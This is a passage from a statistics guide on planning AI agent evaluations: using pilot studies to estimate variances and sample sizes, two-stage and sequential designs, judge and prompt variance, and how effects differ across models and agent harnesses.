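Balance also matters when an evaluator runs only part of an existing benchmark. Huang's replay study looked for the share of tasks that gives the same verdict as the full benchmark, and it included a coverage rule. A partial run that uses a quarter of the tasks must include about a quarter of each group (rounded down) and at least one task from every group. The groups are code repositories for SWE-bench, subject areas for tau-bench (a test of customer-service agents), and combinations of difficulty and data split for AppWorld.

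A random selection almost never satisfies this rule, so an evaluator who wants balance has to build it into the selection. If the team drew 40 of its 160 tasks at random, it would have a 0.6% chance of getting exactly ten from each family. In the replays, random selections of a quarter of the tasks failed the rule 99.96% of the time on both SWE-bench Lite and AppWorld.

The share of tasks that met all of Huang's targets for errors, coverage and unresolved comparisons depended on how large a lead the evaluator required:

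| Benchmark | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | More than 95% | 55% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to keep wrong verdicts rare, but only because the method gave no verdict in 94% of comparisons. The coverage rule is part of the reason the method needs so many tasks. When Huang relaxed the rule by one task per group, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to detect any lead.

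Running the cheapest tasks first saved money but made the comparisons unreliable. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for 11.5% of the cost but failed the coverage rule every time. It also missed four of the five cases in which one agent led by more than 5 points on the full benchmark. This check covers only four agents.

Huang also tried satisfying the coverage rule first and then applying Neyman allocation. On SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough for any lead, 50% for a lead of more than 5 points, and 25% for a lead of more than 10. But the allocation used standard deviations from the completed benchmark, which an evaluator wouldn't have in advance. Estimates from a pilot would do less well.

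All these percentages measure agreement with the full benchmark result, not performance on new tasks. A run that covers 99% of a benchmark will nearly always agree with the full result, even if the benchmark has too few tasks to show which agent is better on new ones.

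## What a pilot can estimate, and how wrong it can be

The plans so far rely on a pilot of 40 tasks, and its estimates are uncertain too. How much this matters depends on what the team uses the pilot for. A pilot works well for finding faults in the tasks and graders and for measuring costs, fairly well for estimating variances, and poorly for estimating the effect of planning.

### Faults and costs

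Even a small pilot will usually catch a common fault. If the grader is broken on 5% of tasks, a random sample of 40 tasks has an 87% chance of including at least one broken task, and a sample of 10 has a 40% chance.

Rao and Jaggi (2026), in *BUDGETBENCH*, ran pilots of a benchmark that limits how much text an agent's model can read at once. Their software for counting tokens undercounted some prompts, so its record of which runs broke the limit was unreliable. Many of the coding prompts were also so short that the methods under comparison sent the model identical text. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that the service that passed requests to the models was storing their replies, and 99.8% of repeat requests got back an exact copy of an earlier one. This would have ruined any estimate of run variance by making the models look perfectly consistent.

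A pilot can also show that the tasks are too easy. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) found a ceiling effect on its original questions in the pilot and added a harder set before the main runs.

Spending and running time are easy to measure in a pilot because every run provides figures for them. The pilot for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a study in which agents analyse financial data, capped spending at $20 per agent for each stage. The median agent took 53 minutes to finish the first stage. If runs in a main study averaged 53 minutes, 160 tasks with three seeds and two conditions would take about 71 hours with 12 runs at a time.

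### Why the pilot's effect is a poor basis for planning

In the team's pilot, planning raised the success rate by 10 ± 9 points. Suppose the team puts 10 points into the power formula and asks for an 80% chance of a significant result with three seeds. The formula gives 84 tasks. But the pilot's estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the number of tasks depends on the square of the effect:

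| Effect in the pilot | Tasks planned | Actual power if the true effect is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 points | 277 | over 99% |
| 10 points | 84 | 80% |
| 14.5 points | 40 | 49% |

An overestimate of one standard error would therefore give the team an even chance of missing a real effect. The pilot's 95% interval runs from 1 to 19 points, and the formula gives more than 8,000 tasks at the low end and 24 at the high end.

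*How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* (Liu and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that a sample size calculated from a pilot's estimated effect has no finite average, because estimates near zero produce very large sample sizes. In one of the paper's simulations, the main study needed 2,008 people. Pilots of 100 people gave a median calculated sample size of 112, and the middle 90% of the calculated sizes ran from 12 to 7,109.

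The practice is still common. Liu and Yamamoto looked at 580 studies registered in 2024 that discussed their sample size and found that 84 relied on an effect from a pilot or an earlier study. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, guidance from a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, lists estimating effect sizes for power calculations among the most common misuses of pilots.

### Following up only the promising pilots

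Researchers often drop an idea if the pilot suggests that the main study would be too large. Kraemer and colleagues (2006) concluded that, in clinical research, the most likely results are that researchers abandon studies worth doing and that the studies they do carry out have too little power. A pilot that overestimates the effect makes the main study look small enough to run, so overestimates are more likely to lead to a main study. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this "follow-up bias". In their simulations it lowered power even when researchers published every result.

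Suppose the team can run at most 160 tasks, and the true effect is 10 points. It will go ahead with the main study only if the pilot shows an effect of at least 7.2 points, so it will abandon a useful planning step 27% of the time. When it goes ahead, the pilot's estimate will average 12 points, and the main study's power will average about 67% instead of 80%.

Some researchers continue only if a pilot is promising without being significant, for instance if the effect is between one and two standard errors from zero. Liu and Yamamoto point out that this rule fixes the range of possible sample sizes before the pilot starts. With 40 pilot tasks and the same number of seeds in both studies, the main study will need between 79 and 314 tasks, whatever the data show. (Their printed formula gives a range a quarter as large, apparently because it drops a factor of 4.)

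A cautious planner can replace the pilot's estimate with the lower end of its 60% confidence interval. Lakens describes this approach, called "safeguard power", as more conservative but not necessarily more accurate. The team's lower end is 6.2 points, which requires 218 tasks.

### The smallest effect that would matter

The alternative is to plan for the smallest effect that would change the decision. Missing a smaller effect does little harm. This threshold comes from a judgment about costs and benefits, so luck in the pilot can't distort it. Lakens considers this approach the strongest justification for a sample size.

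The smallest worthwhile gain can be hard to choose. Lakens notes that people disagree about which effects are worth having, and that the question is especially difficult in research far from any practical use. The choice also greatly affects how many tasks the team needs. With three seeds and 80% power, it needs 335 tasks if the smallest worthwhile gain is 5 points, and about 2,100 if it is 2 points.

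The plan in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with 2 percentage points as the smallest accuracy difference of interest. If the required number of questions exceeds the budget, data collection stays on hold. This guards against a planner deciding that only larger effects matter just to fit the budget.

Planning for a half-width avoids the pilot's effect too, because it needs only the variances.

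### Variance estimates are also uncertain

For a half-width of 5 points with three seeds and equal numbers of tasks per family, the team needs 158 tasks, which it rounds up to 160. To see how far off this could be, suppose the team uses only three of the pilot's five seeds, so that the pilot has the same design as the main study. It calculates the variance within each family, which leaves 40 − 4 = 36 degrees of freedom. (The degrees of freedom are the number of independent pieces of information behind a variance estimate. Each family's average uses up one.)

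If the paired differences are normally distributed, the estimated variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, which gives a 95% range of about 104 to 266 for the number of tasks needed. Using all five seeds narrows this to roughly 118 to 238, because the extra seeds reduce the random variation in each paired difference. Both ranges are wide, but far narrower than the range of 24 to more than 8,000 that comes from using the pilot's estimate of the effect.

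A planner who uses the pilot's variance as it stands will choose too few tasks slightly more than half the time. Browne (1995), in *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination*, recommends planning on an upper confidence limit instead. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, give the formula:

planning variance = pilot variance × *k* / χ²

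Here *k* is the degrees of freedom. For an 80% limit, χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with *k* degrees of freedom falls below 20% of the time. With 36 degrees of freedom it is 28.7, so the variance is multiplied by 1.25, which raises the team's 160 tasks to about 200, or 50 per family. A plan made this way will include enough tasks in 80% of pilots. Browne showed this by simulation, and Kieser and Wassmer (1996) supported it with algebra. They were planning for power, but the same factor applies when planning for a half-width, because the number of tasks needed is proportional to the variance in both cases.

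Whitehead and colleagues also describe a milder correction by Julious and Owen, which adds only 4.5% for a pilot of 40 and 80% power. It allows for the pilot's error on average, whereas Browne's method protects against most unlucky pilots.

A larger pilot needs a smaller correction but costs more itself. If the team won't reuse the pilot's tasks, and the pilot's variance happens to be exactly right, the totals are:

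| Pilot tasks | Main study tasks, using the 80% limit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 226 | 246 |
| 40 | 198 | 238 |
| 60 | 188 | 248 |
| 100 | 180 | 280 |

A pilot of about 40 tasks is therefore sensible for this study. Whitehead and colleagues list fixed rules for pilot size that range from 20 to 70 patients for a two-group trial. They argue that the pilot should be larger when the main study is larger.

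### When scores are near the floor or ceiling

The chi-squared calculation assumes that paired differences are roughly normal. That assumption fails when both conditions pass nearly every task or fail nearly every task, because most paired differences are then zero and a few are large. The estimated variance then depends on how many large differences the pilot happens to include.

Liu and Yamamoto use a general formula for the error in a variance estimate, which one can convert into equivalent degrees of freedom. For 40 tasks with one seed each:

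| Paired differences | Equivalent degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 39 |
| Conditions disagree on 25% of tasks | 27 |
| Conditions disagree on 5% of tasks | 4 |

With only 4 degrees of freedom, Browne's factor would be about 2.4 instead of 1.25, and the chi-squared distribution would be a poor approximation.

If the conditions disagree on 5% of tasks, a pilot of 40 tasks will contain no disagreements 13% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by 1.25. The planner can instead use an upper limit on the disagreement rate. After 40 ties, the 80% upper limit is 3.9%, which gives a planning variance of about 0.039.

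*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* had a similar problem with a rare failure. One agent showed the failure in none of 120 pilot conversations, so the researchers dropped that part of the experiment under a rule they had set in advance. Zero failures in 120 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%.

Variance can also change with the score. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), configurations with higher scores varied less between runs. If the pilot uses easier tasks than the main study, it will therefore tend to underestimate the variance and make the main study too small. In the same experiments, 42% of configurations finished the task in some runs but not in others, so researchers also need to decide before the pilot how to score unfinished runs.

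### Choosing pilot tasks and seeds

If a pilot is used to estimate variances, its tasks should be drawn at random within each family from the same pool as the main study's. Tasks chosen because they were quick or already working may vary less than the rest.

Other aims can justify a different choice. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) considers small trials meant only to show whether a larger trial is worthwhile. In such trials, a sample targeted at certain people can have more power than a representative one, but its result may not generalize. Likewise, a team looking for faults may want the strangest tasks it can find, but it should leave them out of the variance estimate.

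The pilot needs at least two seeds per task. The table shows three ways to use 200 paired runs and the typical error of the resulting estimates, again assuming roughly normal scores:

| Pilot design | Error in the task variance (true value 0.04) | Error in the tasks needed with three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 2 seeds | 0.022 | 19% |
| 40 tasks, 5 seeds | 0.018 | 17% |
| 20 tasks, 10 seeds | 0.020 | 19% |

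The choice of design makes little difference, though more tasks are better for finding faults and covering the families. Even with the best design, the estimate of task variance is typically off by almost half its value. The best number of seeds depends on the square root of the task variance, which reduces the effect of this error. If a task costs twice as much as a paired run, an estimate one standard error too high or too low would suggest 2.6 or 4.3 seeds instead of 3.2, and either choice would cost only a few percent more than the best one.

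### When the team can reuse the pilot

Reusing the pilot's 40 tasks in the final analysis saves money. It is safe if the team drew them the same way as the rest, changed nothing important after the pilot, and would have gone ahead whatever the effect was. If the team rewrote the planning prompt until it did well on those tasks, the tasks are no longer a fair test of the prompt. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) keeps its pilot separate for this reason. Its pilot checks whether the measurements work, and only the full study tests the main hypothesis.

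Including a pilot's data in the final analysis only when the pilot looks promising biases the result. Suppose planning has no effect, and the team continues only if the pilot's estimate is more than one standard error above zero. If it then adds 120 tasks to the original 40 and analyses them together, about 9% of the completed studies will show a significant gain, instead of 2.5%.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, nevertheless argues that dropping weak pilots is an inefficient way to produce false positives. The example supports this, because only 16% of pilots would pass the test, so only 1.4% of all projects would end in a false gain. But readers see only the completed studies, and false gains are more common among those.

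### Two-stage designs

A team can also plan from the start to adjust the number of tasks partway through. The statistician Charles Stein published a method for this in 1945:

1. Run a first batch of tasks and calculate the variance of their paired differences.
2. Put this variance into the sample-size formula, replacing 1.96 with the *t* multiplier for the first batch's degrees of freedom.
3. Run as many more tasks as the formula asks for.
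4. Average all the paired differences and report the chosen half-width around that average.

With 36 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.03, and the team needs about 169 tasks. The pilot has already supplied 40 of them, so 129 remain. With a separate pilot and Browne's correction, the total was 238.

For normal data, Stein's interval has exactly the half-width the team chose and contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, whatever the true variance. That coverage is an average over all the first batches the team might have drawn. If the first batch varies unusually little, the team will run too few tasks, and the interval will still be ± 5 points even if the later tasks vary much more. O'Neill's *Sample size determination with a pilot study* develops another method for planning a confidence interval, which allows for the uncertainty in a preliminary sample's variance.

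An *internal pilot* also treats the first batch as part of the main study, but its final interval uses the variance of all the data. If the first 40 tasks gave a variance of 0.13 instead of 0.1025, the team would raise its target from 158 tasks to 200. The final half-width might be slightly above or below 5 points. If a study stops early because the first batch varied little, its interval will be slightly too narrow, but this bias is small with a first batch of 40.

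The team should have its software report the variance without the average effect, so that the effect can't influence the decision. For clinical trials, Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018) cites Kraemer's suggestion to take estimates only from the pilot's control group. A paired evaluation needs data from both conditions to calculate the variance of the difference, but the team can still keep the average hidden.

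A team that enlarges a study because the effect looks promising needs a different analysis. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) describes a test that combines the two stages with weights fixed in the original plan. Suppose the team plans 40 tasks and then 120, but raises the second stage to 240 after seeing the first result. The second stage keeps the weight planned for 120 tasks, so each of its tasks counts for less. Keeping the original weights holds the false positive rate at the planned level.

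A two-stage design may still leave some error from the first estimate. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, describes a design by Bartroff and Lai that adds a third stage to correct for that error.

### Stopping when the interval looks good

These designs set a rule for the final number of tasks in advance. Repeatedly checking the results and stopping once they look convincing is riskier. If planning had no effect and the team calculated an ordinary 95% interval after every 40 tasks, up to 200, at least one of the five intervals would exclude zero about 14% of the time.

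Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough causes less trouble, since the width depends mostly on the variance. But the team will tend to stop when the estimated variance happens to be too small. If the first ten tasks are all ties, for example, the bootstrap interval has zero width and the team would stop there.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a *confidence sequence* as a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value throughout the study. An evaluator can therefore check the results any number of times, stop at any point, and report the current interval. This interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval from the same number of tasks.

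*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that ends the evaluation when the interval is narrow enough. Bayesian conclusions depend only on the prior and the data, so the stopping rule doesn't change them. The method requires a random order of tasks and a model that stays the same throughout. If the team ran its easy family first, it might stop before reaching the families where planning matters.

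### What the pilot has to vary

A pilot can estimate only the variation it includes. If every run uses the same wording of the planning prompt, the team cannot estimate how much the effect depends on the wording.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends that a small pilot vary whatever will vary in real use, such as prompts, the models that act as judges, and an agent's tools and program loop. Every version should run on the same tasks, so that the evaluator can separate the sources of variance. With N tasks, V prompt versions and K seeds, and leaving out judges and temperature, the variance of an average score is

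σ²(task)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(task × prompt)/(NV) + σ²(run)/(NVK)

The second term doesn't contain N, so more tasks can't reduce it. Suppose the effect of planning varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure). A study with one wording and a nominal half-width of 5 points then has a true half-width of 7.7 points for a claim about planning prompts in general. Using four wordings would reduce that to 5.8 points. If the team will only use one wording, it can treat that wording as fixed and ignore this term.

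The prompts need to ask for the same thing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, four prompts gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many of its answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%.

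Messing tested how well a small pilot guides the design of a larger study. In one comparison, the pilot led to the same qualitative advice as a full run eight times as large. A pilot may therefore show which design changes would help most, even if its variance estimates are rough.

The MMLU test used a pilot of 30 questions from a pool of 200 to decide how to allocate a fixed number of requests to the model. The resulting plan used new questions until they ran out, then repeated questions with different prompts. When the number of requests was larger, this plan's typical error was about half that of a plan that used one prompt and asked each question once. Much of this advantage came from the small pool, because the simpler plan could not use the requests left over after it had asked every question. With plenty of new questions, both plans would have used their requests in much the same way.

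On AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge the answers, differences between the three judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The most thorough design, with five prompts and eight repeats, lowered it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost.

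### Judge error that more tasks can't reduce

Anand studied the effect of judges on comparisons between systems. The main experiment covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompts each, and nine judges that scored answers from 0 to 5. Some judges are consistently more generous to certain systems than other judges are. If σ²(system × judge) is the variance of this favouritism, it adds

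2σ²(system × judge) / number of judges

to the variance of the difference between two systems. As with prompts, the number of tasks doesn't appear. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect was 0.63 points with 30 questions and still 0.54 points with all 80. Anand collected 17 improvements on this benchmark from published papers, and all of them were smaller than that.

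The panel behind these figures included one deliberately weak judge, which exaggerates the disagreement. Anand also measured reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability on MT-Bench would be at most 0.60 for the full panel and 0.80 for the six current models in it. On three other sets of questions, the limit for those six models was between 0.83 and 0.93. These limits treat judges as a random sample, so they don't apply to claims about one particular judge's scores, but such claims are weaker evidence that the better-scoring system is really better.

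Better judging instructions can help more than extra questions. With MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Asking a judge which of two answers is better helped even more, raising the limit for a single judge to 0.99. This estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the low end of its interval, 0.93, is well above the limits for the full panel's 0-to-5 scores. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the evaluator has to run every comparison in both orders.

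If automated tests grade the team's tasks, judge bias isn't a source of error. If a language model grades them, at least two judges should score the same runs in the pilot. A pilot with one judge can't show whether that judge gives higher scores to answers just because they begin with a plan.

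## What a pilot on one model cannot show

A team often pilots a change with one language model, perhaps because it is cheap, and then runs the main study with others. Any faults the team finds in the tasks and graders matter whichever model the agent uses. But the effect of the change, and the estimates used to choose the sample size, may not hold for the other models.

### Success rates and run variance

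With one seed, the variance of a paired difference is roughly *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's success rate. The variance is 0.25 for a model that completes about 50% of tasks and 0.09 for one that completes 90%. For a half-width of 5 points, the team needs 385 tasks with the first model and 139 with the second. If the team pilots on the stronger model and then switches to the weaker one, 139 tasks will give a half-width of 8.3 points instead of 5.

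A pilot on a weak model can lead to too few tasks for a strong one. The strong model's interval will be narrower than planned, but the model also has less room to improve. In the invented example, planning cuts the failure rate from 60% to 50%, which prevents one failure in six. If it also prevented one in six for a model that fails 12% of tasks, the gain would be only 2 points. A half-width of 5 points would then be too wide to be useful, and a half-width of 1 point would require nearly 3,500 tasks.

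Run variance can differ even between models with similar success rates. Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGameEval*, tested 13 models on 84 tasks in the editor for the Roblox game platform. Each model attempted each task 16 times in the same agent program, which is the prompt, tools and loop around the model (often called a harness or scaffold). Two of the models compare as follows:

| Model | Average success rate | At least one success in five attempts | Five successes in five attempts |
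|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 42.9% | 61.2% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40.4% | 53.5% | 27.5% |

GLM-5's results vary more from run to run, so a pilot on Terra would suggest too few seeds for GLM-5.

Run variance also differs between the 94 combinations of model and agent program in *ShellBench* (2026), which ran each combination three times on each task. The share of tasks with mixed results in three runs is on average three times the run variance. Dividing that share by three gives a run variance of 0.088 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.111 for the average combination.

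### How much the required number of tasks varies

Turkel and colleagues compared every pair of their 13 models, 78 pairs in all, using the average difference on each task. For each pair, they calculated the smallest effect that 84 tasks could detect with 80% power. It ranged from 6.2 to 11.7 points, with a median of 9.2. (Without pairing, it would be 18.3.) The last two columns follow from these figures:

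| Pair of models | Smallest detectable effect | Variance of the paired difference | Tasks for a half-width of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most precise | 6.2 points | 0.04 | about 63 |
| Median | 9.2 points | 0.09 | about 139 |
| Least precise | 11.7 points | 0.15 | about 225 |

The least precise comparison needs about 3.6 times as many tasks as the most precise one, on the same benchmark and with the same number of attempts. More attempts would not close this gap. With 16 attempts, run variance adds at most 0.03 to the variance of the paired difference, so most of the median pair's variance of 0.09 comes from real differences between tasks.

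These pairs compare two different models, whereas the team compares one model with and without a planning step. Task variance is probably lower in the team's case, and it may also differ less between models. Even so, it is risky to assume that a variance measured in one comparison will hold in another.

One reason for the large task variance is that models with similar scores often succeed on different tasks. The top five models scored within 1.1 points of one another. If a task counts as solved when a model passes it in most of its 16 attempts, all five models solved the same 27 tasks, and 58 tasks were solved by at least one model. If the five had had the same chance as one another of passing any given task, these counts would typically have been 37 and 47.

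### Which families are noisiest

The models' strengths also depend on the kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 13 models on script-writing tasks and eighth on tasks that change the game scene directly. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on scene changes and fifth on scripts. A task family that is difficult and noisy for one model may therefore be easy and steady for another.

This matters if the team divides its tasks by the pilot's standard deviations. Neyman allocation gave the four families 20, 33, 47 and 60 tasks because family 4 was the noisiest. If the order were reversed on the next model, with a standard deviation of 0.45 in family 1 and 0.15 in family 4, the overall half-width would be 6.1 points, compared with 4.96 for 40 tasks per family. On the pilot's own model, Neyman allocation would have narrowed the half-width by only 0.3 points, so equal numbers are the safer choice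 when the model may change.

### When the effect depends on the model

Planning may help one model more than another. Statisticians call this an interaction between the model and the change. If the effect of planning varies between models with variance σ²(change × model), a study on one model estimates the average effect across models with variance

σ²(change × model) + (ω² + s²/K)/N

As with prompt wordings, adding tasks or seeds can't reduce the first term, and a pilot on one model can't estimate it.

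Suppose effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure). Even a perfect measurement on one model would leave an uncertainty of about ±10 points in the average effect across such models. The uncertainty for the next model is larger, about ±14 points, because both that model and the pilot's model may differ from the average. If the team measured an effect of exactly 10 points on the pilot's model, the effect on the next model could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 24 points.

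Testing more models makes the estimate of the average effect more precise, but slowly. Even if the effect on each model were measured perfectly, the *t* interval for the average would typically have a half-width of 12 points with three models, 6.2 with five and 4.6 with seven.

### How much effects vary in practice

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three agent programs on the same questions, with three attempts per question. One program has the model write a plan without using tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt, much like the team's planning step. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 got its best score with this program, 84.9%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got its worst, 22.6%, which was 23 points below its best.

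Another program divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, its advantage over a single loop of reasoning and tool use depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Gain over the single loop |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 points |

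These gains have a standard deviation of 11 points, and errors in the individual estimates explain only a modest part of that spread. The size of the differences is uncertain, though, because the table leaves out runs affected by a software fault that occurred only with the Claude models. If those runs count as failures, the gain falls to 14.0 points for Opus and 11.2 for Haiku. The single loop also had different tools from the other programs, so the gains are partly due to tools. In a formal test, the effect of the program differed between models however Starace treated the faulty runs.

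*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller differences. It tested ten models in seven agent programs on 274 office and software tasks with partial credit. Switching from Claude Code to OpenCode changed a model's average score by between −2.6 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and +9.5 points (Kimi-K3). These changes had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the ten models, partly due to chance, because each combination of model and program ran only once per task. Switching from Claude Code to Goose changed nine models' scores by between −6.3 and +7.0 points, but Qwen3.8-27B lost 35.8 points. A pilot on any of the other nine models would not have revealed that drop.

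An average over models can hide such differences. In *ShellBench*, the averages of five agent programs over 18 models were within 2.5 points of one another, but for a typical model, the best and worst programs were 8.3 points apart. Chance also widens the gap between a best and a worst score.

The agent program can also affect which model looks better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compared three models with similar leaderboard scores on 100 coding tasks. Changing the agent program reversed the order of two models in 6 of 9 comparisons. Models this close can easily switch order by chance, so the count overstates how much the program matters.

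It is hard to predict which models will benefit most. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote agent programs for weaker ones, and the possible gain shrank as the weaker model improved, because fewer failures remained to fix. Yao and colleagues also found that the choice of program mattered less for models with higher average scores. Starace predicted the same pattern before collecting data, but found that Opus, the most capable of the Claude models, gained the most on the harder questions.

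### Effects that change direction

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced all of a coding agent's usual tools with a single tool for running code. They tried this with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with Codex, using GPT-5.5. Each agent ran three times on 93 computation tasks and 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. The table shows the change in cost compared with the cheaper of two less restricted setups:

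| Tasks | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | −24.6% | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Bug fixing | +14.4% (not significant) | −19.9% |

Success rates stayed within 3 points in all four cases. On the bug-fixing tasks, Codex combined several operations in one call and so read less text. Claude Code had to write a script for each edit and produced 40% more output. Claude Code's cost increased mostly on tasks that at least one setup failed, and it increased by only 4.1% on tasks that every setup passed.

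The increase for Claude Code could be chance, so the evidence for a real reversal is weak. The model and the agent program also changed together, so the difference can't be attributed to the model alone. Still, a team that piloted the restriction with Codex could badly misjudge what the main study would cost with Claude Code, and the best number of seeds depends on that cost.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* varied the language model and kept the agent program the same. The agents had to find and run a published scientific model, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. An agent's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the language model working alone and the scientific model. Raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the average score by 6.7 points for the smallest of three Qwen models and raised it by 2.5 points for the largest.

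Part of the small model's drop came from weak runs that had previously run out of time and now received a score. Among configurations with at least one finished run under every time limit, the small model dropped 4.5 points and the large model gained 3.6. The small model's drop disappeared among configurations with at least three finished runs under every limit.

The same experiment ranked four features of the agent's setup by how much they affected the score. With the largest Qwen model, the information given to the agent mattered most and the time limit tied for third, but with Claude Sonnet 5 the time limit mattered most. A pilot on Qwen could therefore have led a team to test the wrong change on Claude Sonnet 5.

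### Are models fixed or random?

Whether the team's interval should include the first term of the variance formula depends on the claim, as it does for tasks and families. Messing treats models as fixed because evaluators choose judge models deliberately and usually don't want to generalize to a population of models. This removes only the variation in average scores between models. The formula still includes variation in how each model responds to particular items, and Messing advises reporting how much the result changes from model to model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also treats models as fixed and questions as random, which suits a leaderboard because its purpose is to find the best of the listed models.

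Other researchers treat models as random. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) studies what determines how well mathematical ability transfers between languages. Its statistical model includes random effects for models, model families and how each model responds to each language. *DEPART* (2026) treats interactions as random for a more practical reason. Its 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages produce hundreds of interactions to estimate, and random effects allow partial pooling.

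Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates three models rating the same texts with four prompts each. The reliability of their average rating was 0.93 when models were treated as random and 0.98 when they were treated as fixed. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for claims about what these three models judge. Three models are also too few to estimate precisely how much models vary. The estimated variance between models' average ratings was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

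If we treat models as random, we have to say what population they come from. Nobody draws models at random, and models from one provider resemble each other. Turkel and colleagues found that 79% of the variation in ability was between providers rather than between models from the same provider. When they shuffled the provider labels, that share fell to about 25%. Their 13 models from four providers therefore give much less information than 13 independent ones would.

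The fixed claim is right if the team will use planning only with models it has tested. It becomes out of date when the team switches to a new model. A claim that planning helps coding agents in general requires treating models as a random factor, and a handful of current models gives only weak support for claims about future ones.

### The case for a one-model pilot

A pilot on one model is enough if the main study uses the same model and the team makes no broader claim. It also takes one-fifth as many runs as repeating the same pilot on five models.

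One model can find many of the faults in tasks and graders, and some checks need no model at all. Turkel and colleagues tested whether each task's grader accepted the reference solution and rejected a dummy agent that did nothing. They also read every grader that no model had satisfied. Only this last check needed several models, because a failure by one model could just mean that the task is hard for it. The checks led them to drop 4 of their original 117 tasks.

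Interactions may also be too small to affect the decision, though this can depend on the measure. Yao and colleagues used some of their tasks to choose the best agent program for each model, then tested the choices on the remaining tasks. Compared with using one program for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

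### Checking other models at low cost

The team could spread the pilot's 200 paired runs over five models, with 20 tasks and two seeds on each, instead of running 40 tasks with five seeds on one model. Each model's effect would then have a standard error of about 8 points, which is small enough to reveal a collapse like Qwen's with Goose, but too large to reveal a standard deviation of 5 points between models. Each variance estimate would typically be off by about a third, so a 2.8-fold difference in variance between two models would usually show up. Models from different providers are the best choice, because those from one provider tend to behave alike.

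Such a pilot still needs repeated runs. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into parts for the model, the agent program, their interaction and repeated runs. Without repeated runs, a pilot cannot separate the interaction from chance. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that the best agent program for a model changed between three sets of tasks, but it counted only one run per task, so the change could be due to chance.

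Measuring an interaction precisely takes many runs. If the team's main study has a half-width of 5 points on each of two models, the difference between the two effects has a half-width of about 7. Reducing that to 5 would take twice as many tasks on both models, which means four times as many runs as the one-model study. The team would need fewer runs if planning tended to help both models on the same tasks.

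If the team can't pilot every model, it can plan for the largest plausible variance. Under the *p*(1 − *p*) rule, variance is largest at a success rate of 50%, which requires 385 tasks with one seed. Models with success rates of 70% and 90% would need 323 and 139 tasks. The same tasks can serve every model, so the team has to prepare 385 anyway if one of its models succeeds about half the time. Running all three models on all 385 tasks would take 1,155 paired runs, compared with 847 if each model ran only the tasks it needed.

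To avoid those extra runs, the team can set N separately for each model, using an internal pilot of 40 tasks with three seeds. The original model had a variance of 0.1025, so the team planned 158 tasks. A new model with a variance of 0.05 would need 77 tasks, and one with 0.15 would need 231. The team also gets an effect and an interval for each model, which it should report alongside any average.
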